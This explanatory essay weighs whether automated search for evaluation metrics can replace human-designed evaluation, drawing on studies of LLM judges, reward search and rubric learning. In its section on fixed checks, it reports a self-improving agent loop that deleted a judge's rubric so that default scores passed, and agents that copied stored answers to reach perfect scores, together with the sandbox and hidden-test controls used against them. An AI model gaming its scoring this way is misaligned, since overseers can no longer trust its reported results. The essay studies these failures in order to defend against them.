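# Can automated search for better metrics replace hand-designed evaluation in AI research?

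## What an evaluator is, and how evaluators are themselves evaluated

AI researchers who change a model, a prompt or a training method need to know whether the change helped, so they run the system and score its output. An evaluator is anything that assigns a score or a preference to an output or a system. A metric is an evaluator that returns a number and works the same way on every case. For most of the field's history, people designed evaluators by hand, writing the tests, picking the formula or drawing up the marking scheme. Since 2025, several research groups have built metric search systems, which propose many candidate metrics and keep the ones that do best on some outer criterion. Whether search can replace hand design depends on what an evaluator is for and how people can tell a good one from a bad one.

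In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their customer reviews. The descriptions were meant to help sell the products, so they should leave out anything negative from the reviews, and they should not be too long. Two of the researchers graded every description by hand and found 51 good and 49 bad. In this example, those grades are the target judgement, which an automatic evaluator should reproduce. Any measurable score that stands in for them is a proxy.

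### Kinds of evaluator, from the most designed to the least

A test suite is a set of small programs, each of which checks one property. For the product descriptions, code can check the word count, the formatting and the absence of links. Each program returns pass or fail, and a programmer can read the code to see exactly why. But code is a poor way to check meaning. One automated tool that Shankar and colleagues ran for comparison produced a function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", so a complaint worded differently would pass.

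An overlap formula scores a description by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human-written reference. BLEU and ROUGE, long the standard metrics for translation and summarisation, work this way. Someone designs the formula once and everybody reuses it, but each new task needs references, so here a person would first have to write 100 reference descriptions. The formula also does not measure meaning. In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on language processing, Hashimoto (2025) gives the example of a student who is asked about enjoying the lectures, with "Heck yes!" as the reference answer. "Heck no!" scores 0.67 despite meaning the opposite, while "Yup" scores 0.

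A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights. A rubric for the product descriptions might give four points for saying nothing negative, three for explaining what the product does and one for length. Its author chooses the criteria and weights, but someone still has to apply them to produce a score, and must decide, for example, whether "sturdier than it looks" counts as negative.

The evaluator is increasingly an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs. It takes instructions, perhaps including a rubric, along with one or two outputs, and returns a grade or a choice. Shankar and colleagues used one to check for the absence of negative reviews, a criterion that code handled badly. The person who writes the prompt has less control over the standard than the prompt suggests. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites two studies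 in which more detailed instructions made little difference to how well judges performed, a sign that the models rely on standards of quality learned in training.

With a reward model nobody writes criteria at all. People look at pairs of descriptions and mark the better one, and training then fits a function *r* that gives the better one the higher number. The usual recipe assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

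so equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Once trained, the model takes in a single description and returns a single number. An LLM judge that works by comparison needs two descriptions at once, a difference that *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, has to allow for when it tests both kinds.

Metric search also starts from human labels, but it can produce a metric that a person can read. A program proposes criteria, runs them on the labelled outputs, and keeps and weights those that best predict the labels. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for the same product descriptions with fewer than 100 labels, whereas reward models typically need thousands. The finished metric takes a description and returns a weighted score. People still design the search and supply the labels. Reward models and searched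 metrics are both learned evaluators, since a machine fits or generates their criteria, weights or parameters.

### Three uses of a score

Researchers use an evaluator's scores to report how good a system is, to choose among candidates, and to train a system. An evaluator can be adequate for one of these uses and poor for another.

Shankar and colleagues ended up with four checks for the descriptions, three in code and one by LLM judge. Together the checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On the full hundred, that means about 36 bad descriptions and 20 good ones failed, and the other 44 passed. A team that reported the pass rate as the share of good descriptions would report 44%, which is close to the true 51% because the two kinds of error partly cancel. If the team published only the descriptions that passed, about 70% of them would be good, up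 from 51%, but it would throw away 20 good ones. Where checks sit between a live system and its users, each false failure can also trigger another run of the model and a longer wait.

When an evaluator's scores are reported, they should be accurate on average and mean the same thing next year or in another laboratory. If the evaluator is only used to choose among candidates, it just has to rank them in the right order. For example, a judge that adds ten points to every score will still pick the same winner, even though the scores it reports are wrong.

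An evaluator used for training must meet more requirements. It repeatedly scores individual outputs, and the system shifts towards whatever scores well. Errors on single outputs therefore matter, as does the size of the gaps between scores, because some training methods use the difference between a better and a worse output as their signal. The system may also start to produce outputs unlike any on which people checked the evaluator. Gehrmann therefore argues that researchers who build metrics and those who build reward models should share their methods, but that metrics and reward models cannot replace each other.

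### Meta-evaluation and Kendall's tau

Meta-evaluation means measuring how good an evaluator is, usually by its agreement with the target judgement. Machine translation has the longest record of meta-evaluation. Since 2007, the field's annual WMT competition has collected translations from many systems, gathered human judgements of them, and compared automatic metrics by how closely their scores follow those judgements. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that nearly two decades of work have produced no consensus on how to measure this agreement.

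One common measure is Kendall's tau (τ), which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. For n items without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The value runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings, and random ordering gives 0 on average. Suppose a person and a metric rank four product descriptions as follows.

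| Description | Person's rank | Metric's rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings agree on A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D, and disagree on A–B and C–D, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

Without ties, the share of pairs that the metric orders as the person does is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.3 therefore means that they agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for random ordering. Many published values for open-ended tasks are around 0.3, which is much weaker agreement than the word "correlation" may suggest.

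τ also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes fall. The metric in the table ranks B first, so anyone using it to choose a single description would choose the wrong one. A metric that ranks the descriptions A, C, D, B has the same τ of 0.33, but its top choice is correct. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises this problem for search engine evaluation, where LLM judges can produce leaderboards that correlate well with human ones but still fail to identify the best systems.

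Ties cause a different problem. People graded the 100 descriptions only as good or bad, so 2,451 of the 4,950 pairs are tied. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that the variants of τ differ mainly in how they treat such pairs. Under tau-b, a widely used variant, a metric that gave every description a different score and ranked all 51 good ones above all 49 bad ones would reach only 0.71. So a τ from good-or-bad grades is not comparable with a τ from fine-grained ratings, and the 65% conversion does not apply to it.

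Researchers can compare an evaluator with people on single outputs, or average its scores for each system and compare the resulting rankings of systems. The two methods can give very different results. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current LLM judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. On single comparisons, the judges agreed poorly with the voters. The median Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.22. Agreement on the ranking of the nine systems varied widely between judges. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the worst judge ordered 21 as the voters did (Kendall's τ = 0.17), and the best two ordered 34 (τ = 0.89).

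Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of those two, with a kappa of only 0.27. Averaging makes this possible because random errors on single answers largely cancel over hundreds of comparisons, though a consistent bias towards one system's style does not. Some of the disagreement is probably also noise in the human votes, since each comparison had only one vote. Han and Kim caution that with nine systems, the rankings alone cannot separate random from systematic error. They also found that two cheap models agreed with the voters more closely than two larger ones. They read this as a sign that the cheap models' preferences are closer to those of Arena users, which does not make their verdicts more correct.

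### Three kinds of validity

AI researchers have borrowed terms for that distinction from psychological testing. Criterion validity is how well a score tracks a trusted reference, such as the hand grades for the descriptions. Kendall's tau is one way to measure it. Criterion validity can't be computed without a trusted reference, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves it out of its review.

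Content validity is whether an evaluation covers everything that matters about the quality being measured or, in the words of *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), "only an easily measurable subset". Construct validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats construct validity as the overarching concept and the other kinds of validity as evidence for it. Ryan and colleagues test construct validity by altering outputs. A metric's score should drop when an output gets worse and hold steady when the output is only rephrased.

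A word counter shows why criterion validity is not enough. Many of the bad descriptions were too long, so a metric that rewarded brevity might correlate fairly well with the grades. But it would give an empty description the highest score, and it would fail to catch any short description that repeated a complaint.

### What "replace" could mean

People do three separate jobs in hand-designed evaluation. They write the metric, label the examples that show whether it works, and decide what counts as good. Automated search might take over any of these jobs, so whether it can replace people is a separate question for each one.

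The smallest change is to automate writing the metric, which has already happened in some settings. AutoMetrics generates the criteria and sets their weights using about 80 human labels, though how well the resulting metric performs is a separate question. Removing the labels is a bigger change, because the search fits its metric to them and people would use them to check it. If people also stopped deciding what counts as good, the system would choose both the goal and how to measure it, and a high correlation with human judgement would no longer be the obvious test of success.

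Labelling outputs is hard to separate from deciding what counts as a good one. Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners build checks for a different task, in which a model picked out well-known names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw kinds of failure they had not foreseen. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers use the term "criteria drift" for this process, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Nine people on one task is a small sample, but if the pattern is general, a system that spares people the labelling also removes one way they find out what they want.

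## The case for finding metrics by search

Grading the product descriptions by hand covered only one narrow task, and advocates of metric search argue that people cannot repeat this work for every task AI systems take on. They also argue that a fixed test limits how much a self-improving system can improve, and that machine-made evaluators have already beaten hand-written ones. More generally, they argue that methods based on computation tend to overtake those based on human knowledge.

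### Tasks without a written metric

Many recent discovery systems use a kind of evolutionary search. A language model writes a batch of programs, a scoring function ranks them, and the model rewrites the best ones. *The Metric Trap* (2026), an essay in favour of metric search, lists ten such systems. Eight use a fixed numeric score or benchmark, and two use an LLM judge whose instructions do not change during the search.

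A fixed score works well in mathematics and code optimisation, where a program can check a construction or time a run. But nobody has a formula for the therapeutic value of a drug, the interest of a scientific hypothesis or the quality of a software design. The essay claims, without giving a count, that most problems are like these. Even where people can write a metric, they often struggle to write a good one. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of people who work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Of those surveyed, 92% said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

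*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the view. The team wanted an agent to keep learning new skills indefinitely in a simulated world, so they needed a way to choose what it should practise next. Researchers had tried formulas for novelty and diversity, but an agent can score well on those with trivial variations, such as endlessly rearranging silverware. The team asked a language model instead, because its training text is full of people writing about what interests or bores them.

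In one test, an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, could practise 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. The training program favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, and it cut the sampling weight of any task that GPT-3 labelled boring to a thousandth. The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 without GPT-3's labels and 3 when it practised tasks at random.

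However, Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and a filter with those answers built in did about as well as GPT-3. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recover a distinction people already had in mind, which is still useful because nobody has to turn the distinction into a formula. The method also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", which a simple rule against larger numbers would miss.

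In a simulated kitchen, the team went further and had GPT-4 invent the tasks and write the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. Each new task comes with its own metric, so no expert has to write one. But the checks can miss part of the task. For "Slice the potato with the knife", GPT-4's code required the agent to see the potato and the knife and end up with a sliced potato, but not to use the knife.

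In the follow-up *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones before accepting it. *The Metric Trap* objects that even there, the instructions defining "interesting" never change. But the collection of earlier tasks grows, so the model can judge the same task differently later under the same instructions.

### The ceiling of a fixed test

A self-improving system changes its own code, runs a test and keeps the changes that raise its score, so it has no basis for keeping an improvement that the test does not measure. Once most candidates pass, the test no longer separates good changes from bad ones. *The Metric Trap* compares this to a track meet where the qualifying time never changes. Fixed benchmarks can also become vulnerable to gaming, as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) note in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*.

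David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, made a related argument in a 2025 essay. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they wrote that having experts judge an agent's actions usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", since the agent cannot discover strategies that the experts undervalue. Their remedy is "grounded rewards", meaning signals from the environment. They object to people judging actions by opinion, which is different from saying that a system should develop its own standard of success.

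Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested fixed and changing objectives in Core War, a game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. They first had a language model evolve programs against a single human-written opponent, with a separate run for each of 294 opponents. At least one of the evolved programs could beat or tie 96.3% of the opponents. On average, a single program beat or tied only 27.9% of them, having mostly learned to beat the one it trained against.

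Kumar and colleagues then ran the search in rounds, and each new program had to do well against the winners of earlier rounds. They measured progress against 317 human-written programs. Across 96 runs, the average share of these that a program could beat or tie rose from round to round, and one program reached 84.5%. This supports the argument about ceilings, although each round also adds more search, so the changing opponents may not explain all of the improvement.

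Kumar and colleagues wrote the scoring formula, which at every time step divides a fixed number of points equally among the programs still running. The formula and the rules of the game stayed the same throughout, and only the list of opponents changed. Changing opponents can also produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles were common when each program had to beat only the previous winner. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

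### Discriminators and self-play

Advocates point to older cases in which researchers made progress once they stopped trying to write the metric by hand. Before 2014, people who trained image generators had no formula for "looks real", and comparing images pixel by pixel produced blurry averages. A generative adversarial network (GAN) solves this with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The generator trains to fool the discriminator, which improves as the generated images do.

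Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the same idea to train an agent to copy an expert, and they set out what an ideal discriminator measures. For any action in a given situation, its raw output is

x = log(p_expert / p_agent),

where the two terms are how often the expert and the agent end up doing that. If x is 0, they do it equally often. For images, the same formula compares how common an image is in the real collection with how often the generator produces it. The discriminator therefore measures distance from a set of examples that people chose. If they chose only photographs of cats, it would reject a flawless photograph of a dog.

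Self-play is the other standard precedent. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games or a hand-written formula for judging positions, and became better than any human player. *The Metric Trap* concludes that nobody had to define good play mathematically. This is true of individual moves, but the rules of Go define exactly who has won. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate which positions lead to a win, so it replaced a hand-written proxy for winning but not the goal itself.

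### How a search for reward functions works

Searches for reward functions are closer to current metric search because they produce a new scoring formula. Suppose a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. A reward for success alone would come too rarely for the robot to learn from, so engineers write a reward function that also gives partial credit, such as for turning the object closer to that angle. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reward function in the following steps.

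1. People supply a description of the task, the simulator's source code and a fitness function F, which scores the finished behaviour. For the hand, F counts consecutive successes in bringing the object close enough to the target angle.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as code.
3. For each candidate, a standard algorithm trains a policy, the program that controls the robot, to collect as much of that reward as possible. F then scores each trained policy.
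4. The search picks the candidate with the highest F and gives GPT-4 a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses this to write 16 new candidates.
5. After five rounds, the search keeps the best reward function it has found. Ma and colleagues ran the whole process five times for each task, so it could try up to 400 candidates.

The search looks for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy trained on R. The summary in step 4 is needed because F indicates that a reward failed but not why. Without the summary, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

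In one example, GPT-4's first reward for turning an object was the sum of a score for the angle and a measure of the distance between the fingertips and the object. Later edits made the angle score stricter, put limits on the distance score and added a penalty for spinning. As written, the penalty is largest just above a threshold speed and shrinks as the object spins faster, the reverse of what an engineer would probably intend. The search keeps whichever reward trains the policy with the highest F, even if the reward contains odd terms like this one.

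This process found rewards that matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. A few were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards but still trained much better policies. This is good evidence that search can find a better training signal than specialists write, at least when F is available.

But the benchmark designers wrote F, and it could be crude. For a humanoid robot told to run as fast as possible, F measured only how far it moved forward. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may not match what people want, so they also tried a version in which a person watched the robot and described in words what to correct. When 20 people were shown videos of robots trained with and without these comments, a large majority preferred the one trained with them, which ran a little more slowly but had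 a safer and more stable gait.

Chirra and colleagues searched for a smaller part of an evaluator. In their kind of imitation learning, a formula turns the discriminator's output x into a reward for the agent. One widely used formula, from a method called GAIL, is log(1 + e^x). GPT-4.1 mini combined and rewrote four human-designed formulas, and the search tested 200 candidates in three hours on a simple version of Space Invaders. The winner was

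r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1).

In practice, the new formula rewards near-random play much less than GAIL does. At x = −2, the agent does something about seven times as often as the expert, which was typical of near-random play in these experiments. GAIL's reward there is still 18% of its value at x = 0, where agent and expert match, while the new formula's reward falls to less than 1% of its own value at x = 0.

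On the game used for the search, the agent's behaviour came 20% closer to the expert's than with GAIL, and its score was 12.5% higher. The formula also beat all four human-designed ones on two other games. On simulated robots, its mean was higher than every rival's, but its median was slightly lower than one of theirs. When Chirra and colleagues varied how they stabilised the discriminator, GAIL did better in two of five settings.

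People again chose the outer criterion. Chirra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to shift to become another, to compare the agent's behaviour with the expert's. The expert was a policy trained on the simulator's own rewards.

*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) searched for a learning rule, which determines how an agent updates itself after experience. The researchers replaced the usual equations with a neural network and let a large population of agents learn under it in different environments. They then repeatedly adjusted the network to improve the agents' performance. A rule found on 57 Atari games outperformed many existing rules, including on kinds of games not used in the search. This is a weaker precedent for evaluation than the reward searches, since the agents still learned from the games' own scores. People also chose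 the games and the structure of the network, which limits the rules the search can find.

Advocates can fairly reply that the remaining human work is small. Measuring how far a robot has run takes one line of code, while an expert needs many attempts to write a reward that teaches it to run. However, the successes all come from tasks with an outer criterion that is reliable and easy to measure, while the argument about unwritten metrics concerns drugs, hypotheses and designs that have no such criterion. A second search could look for F, but something would then have to score that search too, a regress that critics of this view emphasise.

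### The bitter lesson applied to evaluation

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI methods that use computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this to his later essay with Silver, which warns that developers will eventually run out of high-quality human data. Expert labels and hand-written rubrics are human data too. *The Metric Trap* concludes that systems that evolve their own evaluation will eventually beat those that rely on people to design it.

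Some evidence suggests that metric search improves with computation, as the lesson predicts. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of search produced better rewards than the same number of first attempts, and that GPT-4 wrote better rewards than GPT-3.5. Today's models are far stronger than either. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered also improved as they added more environments and experience. However, Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger models in preliminary experiments.

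Using search to find metrics is harder to defend when the system also sets the standard for judging its own results. In Go, the rules determine which of two programs is stronger, regardless of how they were built. To show that one evaluation method is better than another, researchers need a measure that neither method produced, such as performance against the 317 human-written programs in Core War. For a scientific hypothesis or a software design, that measure would have to come from people's judgement or from how the work turns out later.

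## The case for keeping evaluation designed by people

People who want to keep evaluation in human hands argue that if a search cannot show that its own metric is good, the standard has to come from outside the search, and people should set it openly. They also hold that a metric reflects a choice about what matters, that people should be able to read it, and that nobody can compare scores over time if the metric keeps changing.

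### The regress argument

A metric search chooses among candidates using an outer criterion, which is itself a metric because it assigns scores. Searching for that criterion would require another criterion, so the chain can only end at one that no search produced. That final criterion was the benchmark designers' fitness function for the robot rewards, and human grades of the product descriptions for Ryan and colleagues.

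The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every self-improvement loop uses some signal in place of human judgement, and can improve only as far as that signal is a good substitute. It ranks these signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, the results of running code, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers.

This ranking assumes that someone has already chosen a target. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. The survey uses the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that works properly but optimizes for an objective no longer worth pursuing. Noticing this requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own.

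One reply is to train the verifier as well, which some researchers already do. The survey treats as open whether this removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

The regress argument shows that a search cannot supply its own final criterion, but that criterion does not have to be a metric written by people. It can be something much smaller, such as the rules of a game or a few dozen labels. Experiments are needed to find out how much people have to supply.

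### What a grader needs from people

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed parts of the rubrics for 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams to find out which parts LLM judges rely on. A frontier model extracted the official answers from the published files and, where the examiners had published them, the marking criteria and the points for each level.

Two cheaper models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered all the questions. The same six configurations then graded every set of answers three times. They also graded a sheet of official answers and an empty sheet, which made 3,456 grades in total. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

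ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_judges + V_residual),

where each V is a share of the variation in scores. An ICC of 1 means that the score depends only on the answer, so any judge would give the same one. With the full guidance the ICC was 0.92, and six more expensive judges gave almost the same scores as the cheap ones.

For 12 questions that had detailed rubrics, the six judges then regraded the same answers with less guidance. The ICC on these questions was 0.880 with the full rubric, and it barely changed, to 0.888, when Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

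Withholding the official answer did less damage when the judges could work it out. On a mathematics question, they still separated the six models' answers as widely as before, but on questions that only the official answer could settle, the spread shrank to about a third of its former size. More reasoning effort also began to help, because the judges now had to solve a question before they could grade it.

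No human marker graded these answers, so the ICC measures only how well the judges agreed, not how accurate they were. The main check on accuracy is that the sheet of official answers received 99% of full marks with the full guidance, and the empty sheet always received zero. Three of the 12 questions had no official answer. The judges also gave all six models' essays nearly the same marks under every condition, and without human markers Lin could not determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges had failed to distinguish them.

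For questions with a definite answer, reliable grading came mostly from the answer the examiners wrote, and their detailed criteria added very little. This supports keeping people involved, but it counts against the view that people contribute mainly by writing rubrics.

Criteria matter much more when there is no official answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses to users' requests and had experts write a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. LLM judges then chose the better response in each pair, using either the experts' criteria or their own. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference on 58.0% of pairs when it used its own criteria and 85.3% when it used the experts'. Across seven judges, the experts' criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points, and generating more criteria or revising them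 did not close the gap.

In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries in "all the cases". The experts' rubric required the response to acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, so a response that falsely claimed to be complete scored higher. However, Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs of responses, including many where the worse one was longer or better formatted, so the gap between the experts' and the model's rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

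Three months later, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the gap without asking anyone to write criteria. They started with about 36,600 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. A language model proposed criteria that separated the better response from the worse one, and training gave each criterion a weight. The system then found pairs it still judged wrongly or with little confidence and added criteria for them. For each new request, it selected six criteria from the collection.

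The same judge scored 82.8% on RubricBench with these learned rubrics, 83.1% with the experts' rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. The learned rubrics trailed the experts' mainly on safety, where they scored 83.8% against 92.5%. The training pairs came from one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the learned criteria may still fit the preferences in that dataset better than those in other datasets.

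The experts' criteria can therefore be replaced, at least outside safety. But a large number of human choices replaced them, so people still supplied the information about what they wanted.

### Deciding what counts as good

The regress argument would matter less if the final criterion were a fact that people could look up. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that for many concepts it is not. Nobody can observe fairness or a teacher's effectiveness directly, so researchers must decide what the concept means and then find something measurable to represent it. People often disagree about the meaning.

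Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition counts innocent people who are arrested and misses people who commit crimes without being arrested. An automated search could find a formula that predicts arrests accurately, but it could not determine whether arrests are the right thing to predict. Jacobs and Wallach hold that disputes over what a concept means are disputes about values. They want people to have these disputes openly, because the people a system affects can rarely take part once the choice is hidden in mathematics.

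Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to generative AI. They separate the definition of a concept from the instrument that measures it. To measure how often a model demeans social groups, for example, researchers might first list the kinds of language that count, such as comparing a group to animals, and then write instructions for human raters or train a classifier. Members of those groups might object that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". If raters had followed the incomplete list, a metric found by automated search could match their labels perfectly and still repeat the omission.

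Wallach and colleagues argue that agreement with labelled data is not enough to validate a metric, because abstract concepts have no labels that everyone accepts. They also recommend other checks, such as whether the scores predict related events and what happens when people act on those scores.

The choice of labels can also change which evaluator ranks best. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied ratings where more than one answer is reasonable. A rater may think a comment could fairly count as either toxic or not toxic, but the usual form allows only one choice. When the researchers tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. A metric search that maximises agreement with single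 forced labels could make the same mistake across many more candidates.

The argument from values requires people to define the concept and decide whose judgement counts, but not to build the measuring instrument. Under the separation that Wallach and colleagues propose, people could agree on a definition and a machine could then search for the best way to measure it. The danger is that a team skips the first step and treats whatever labels it has as the definition.

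### Can people read the metric?

People can dispute a metric more easily if they can see how it works. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for users of the evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve, tells them to design tests at three levels: whether a program is safe to run, whether it is correct and how well it performs. It also tells them to calculate the score in ordinary code rather than with a language model, which lets anyone who doubts a score trace the calculation line by line.

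However, a machine can also produce a readable metric. The rubrics that Sun and colleagues learned are written criteria with numerical weights, so a person can delete a criterion that looks wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes SHARP, a system for financial trading agents that evolves a written rubric so that people can inspect each version, compare it with the last and go back if necessary.

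A rubric written by an expert can also be less transparent than it looks, because an LLM judge may not follow it. In one case from RubricBench, the experts required complete replacement code. The judge wrote that one response failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Reading the rubric would not have revealed this. Metrics that run as code are therefore easier to inspect than metrics that depend on a model's judgement, and a person or a search can produce either kind.

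### Fixed checks around a self-improving agent

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, makes the practical case for rules that a model cannot override, drawing on several months of running self-improving agents in production. The agents analysed contracts, checked documents for legal compliance and rated code quality. An automated loop rewrote their instructions, tested the new version and kept changes that raised the score. The loop used ten sets of test cases, nine of them for legal and commercial documents, and an LLM judge helped to score the results.

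Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure, which fall into four groups: biased judgements, faults in the scoring code, wrong reference labels and exploitation of the score. In one early test, the loop deleted the entire rubric of a code-quality judge it was meant to improve. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the scoring code filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The default was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the broken prompt, and a person found the problem during an audit. In another case, an incorrect label led the loop to remove correct tax rules from an agent's instructions. Some agents also found stored answers and scored 100% on a set of cases where they scored 68% without them.

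Wahi kept an LLM judge to review proposed changes, but only as an adviser, and added five controls.

- Agents run in a sandbox without access to files that might contain answers.
- The models that propose and review changes cannot apply them, and they see only the training cases.
- Code rejects any change that breaks the output format, adds too many examples or tells the agent to use forbidden tools, even if the LLM judge approves it.
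- Some test cases stay hidden from the models that propose changes.
- Each set includes a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Removing file access stopped the agents from copying answers. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 changes or results that the controls rejected or reversed. Six were changes that the LLM reviewer had approved but that lowered the agent's score in testing, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

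The count somewhat overstates the controls' success. It includes the deleted rubric, which a person caught, and two changes that broke the limit on examples, although the optimiser's instructions allowed that many. The final test is also not completely deterministic, because an LLM judge decides whether some outputs pass.

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by changing its rubric, but four rounds of changes produced no gain in exact agreement with the reference scores. Having the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of only five of the 54 code directories. A model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54. These results are weak evidence that better wording cannot help.

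Overall, the report supports putting fixed rules around a learned judge but not replacing the judge, since no mechanical rule can determine whether a contract review is sensible. Wahi lists several of the judge's errors as unsolved, including treating a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal contract term. Two of the four groups of failures came from the scoring code and the reference labels, the parts that defenders of hand design usually trust most.

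### Comparing scores over time

If a system scores 70 on one version of a metric and 75 on the next, the system may have improved or the metric may have become easier. Defenders of hand-designed evaluation argue that a fixed test avoids this problem, while an automated search creates it each time it revises the metric.

Advocates of search can reply that designed graders also contain errors and change. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) gives them good evidence. Liu checked two carefully maintained public leaderboards for AI agents. On one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for an airline customer-service test by 13 points. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways, and the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader scored only 51% of that agent's conversations.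 The leaderboard counted the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing conversations by the same rule, the agent's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared.

The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, another test of customer-service agents. Its maintainers corrected the grader for banking tasks, announced the change and re-graded old results using the same agent conversations. Among 17 submissions, this reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The overall ranking changed little (Kendall's τ is about 0.94 if ties are ignored), but a move of four places matters to someone choosing a model.

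Other changes did more damage. New criteria for airline tasks changed the result of 77 of 800 saved conversations, and the maintainers had not warned that the scores were no longer comparable. When Liu re-graded four files of telecom conversations, the software misread how the agents had run and, without showing an error, produced invalid scores that were 59 to 82 points lower.

Human design therefore does not guarantee that a metric is correct or stable. Because the code and conversations were public, Liu could find the errors without running any agents. Liu recommends that leaderboards report how many conversations the grader scored, name the grader version beside each result, and publish the scores before and after any re-grade. The maintainers of τ²-bench now put results from incompatible versions on separate pages.

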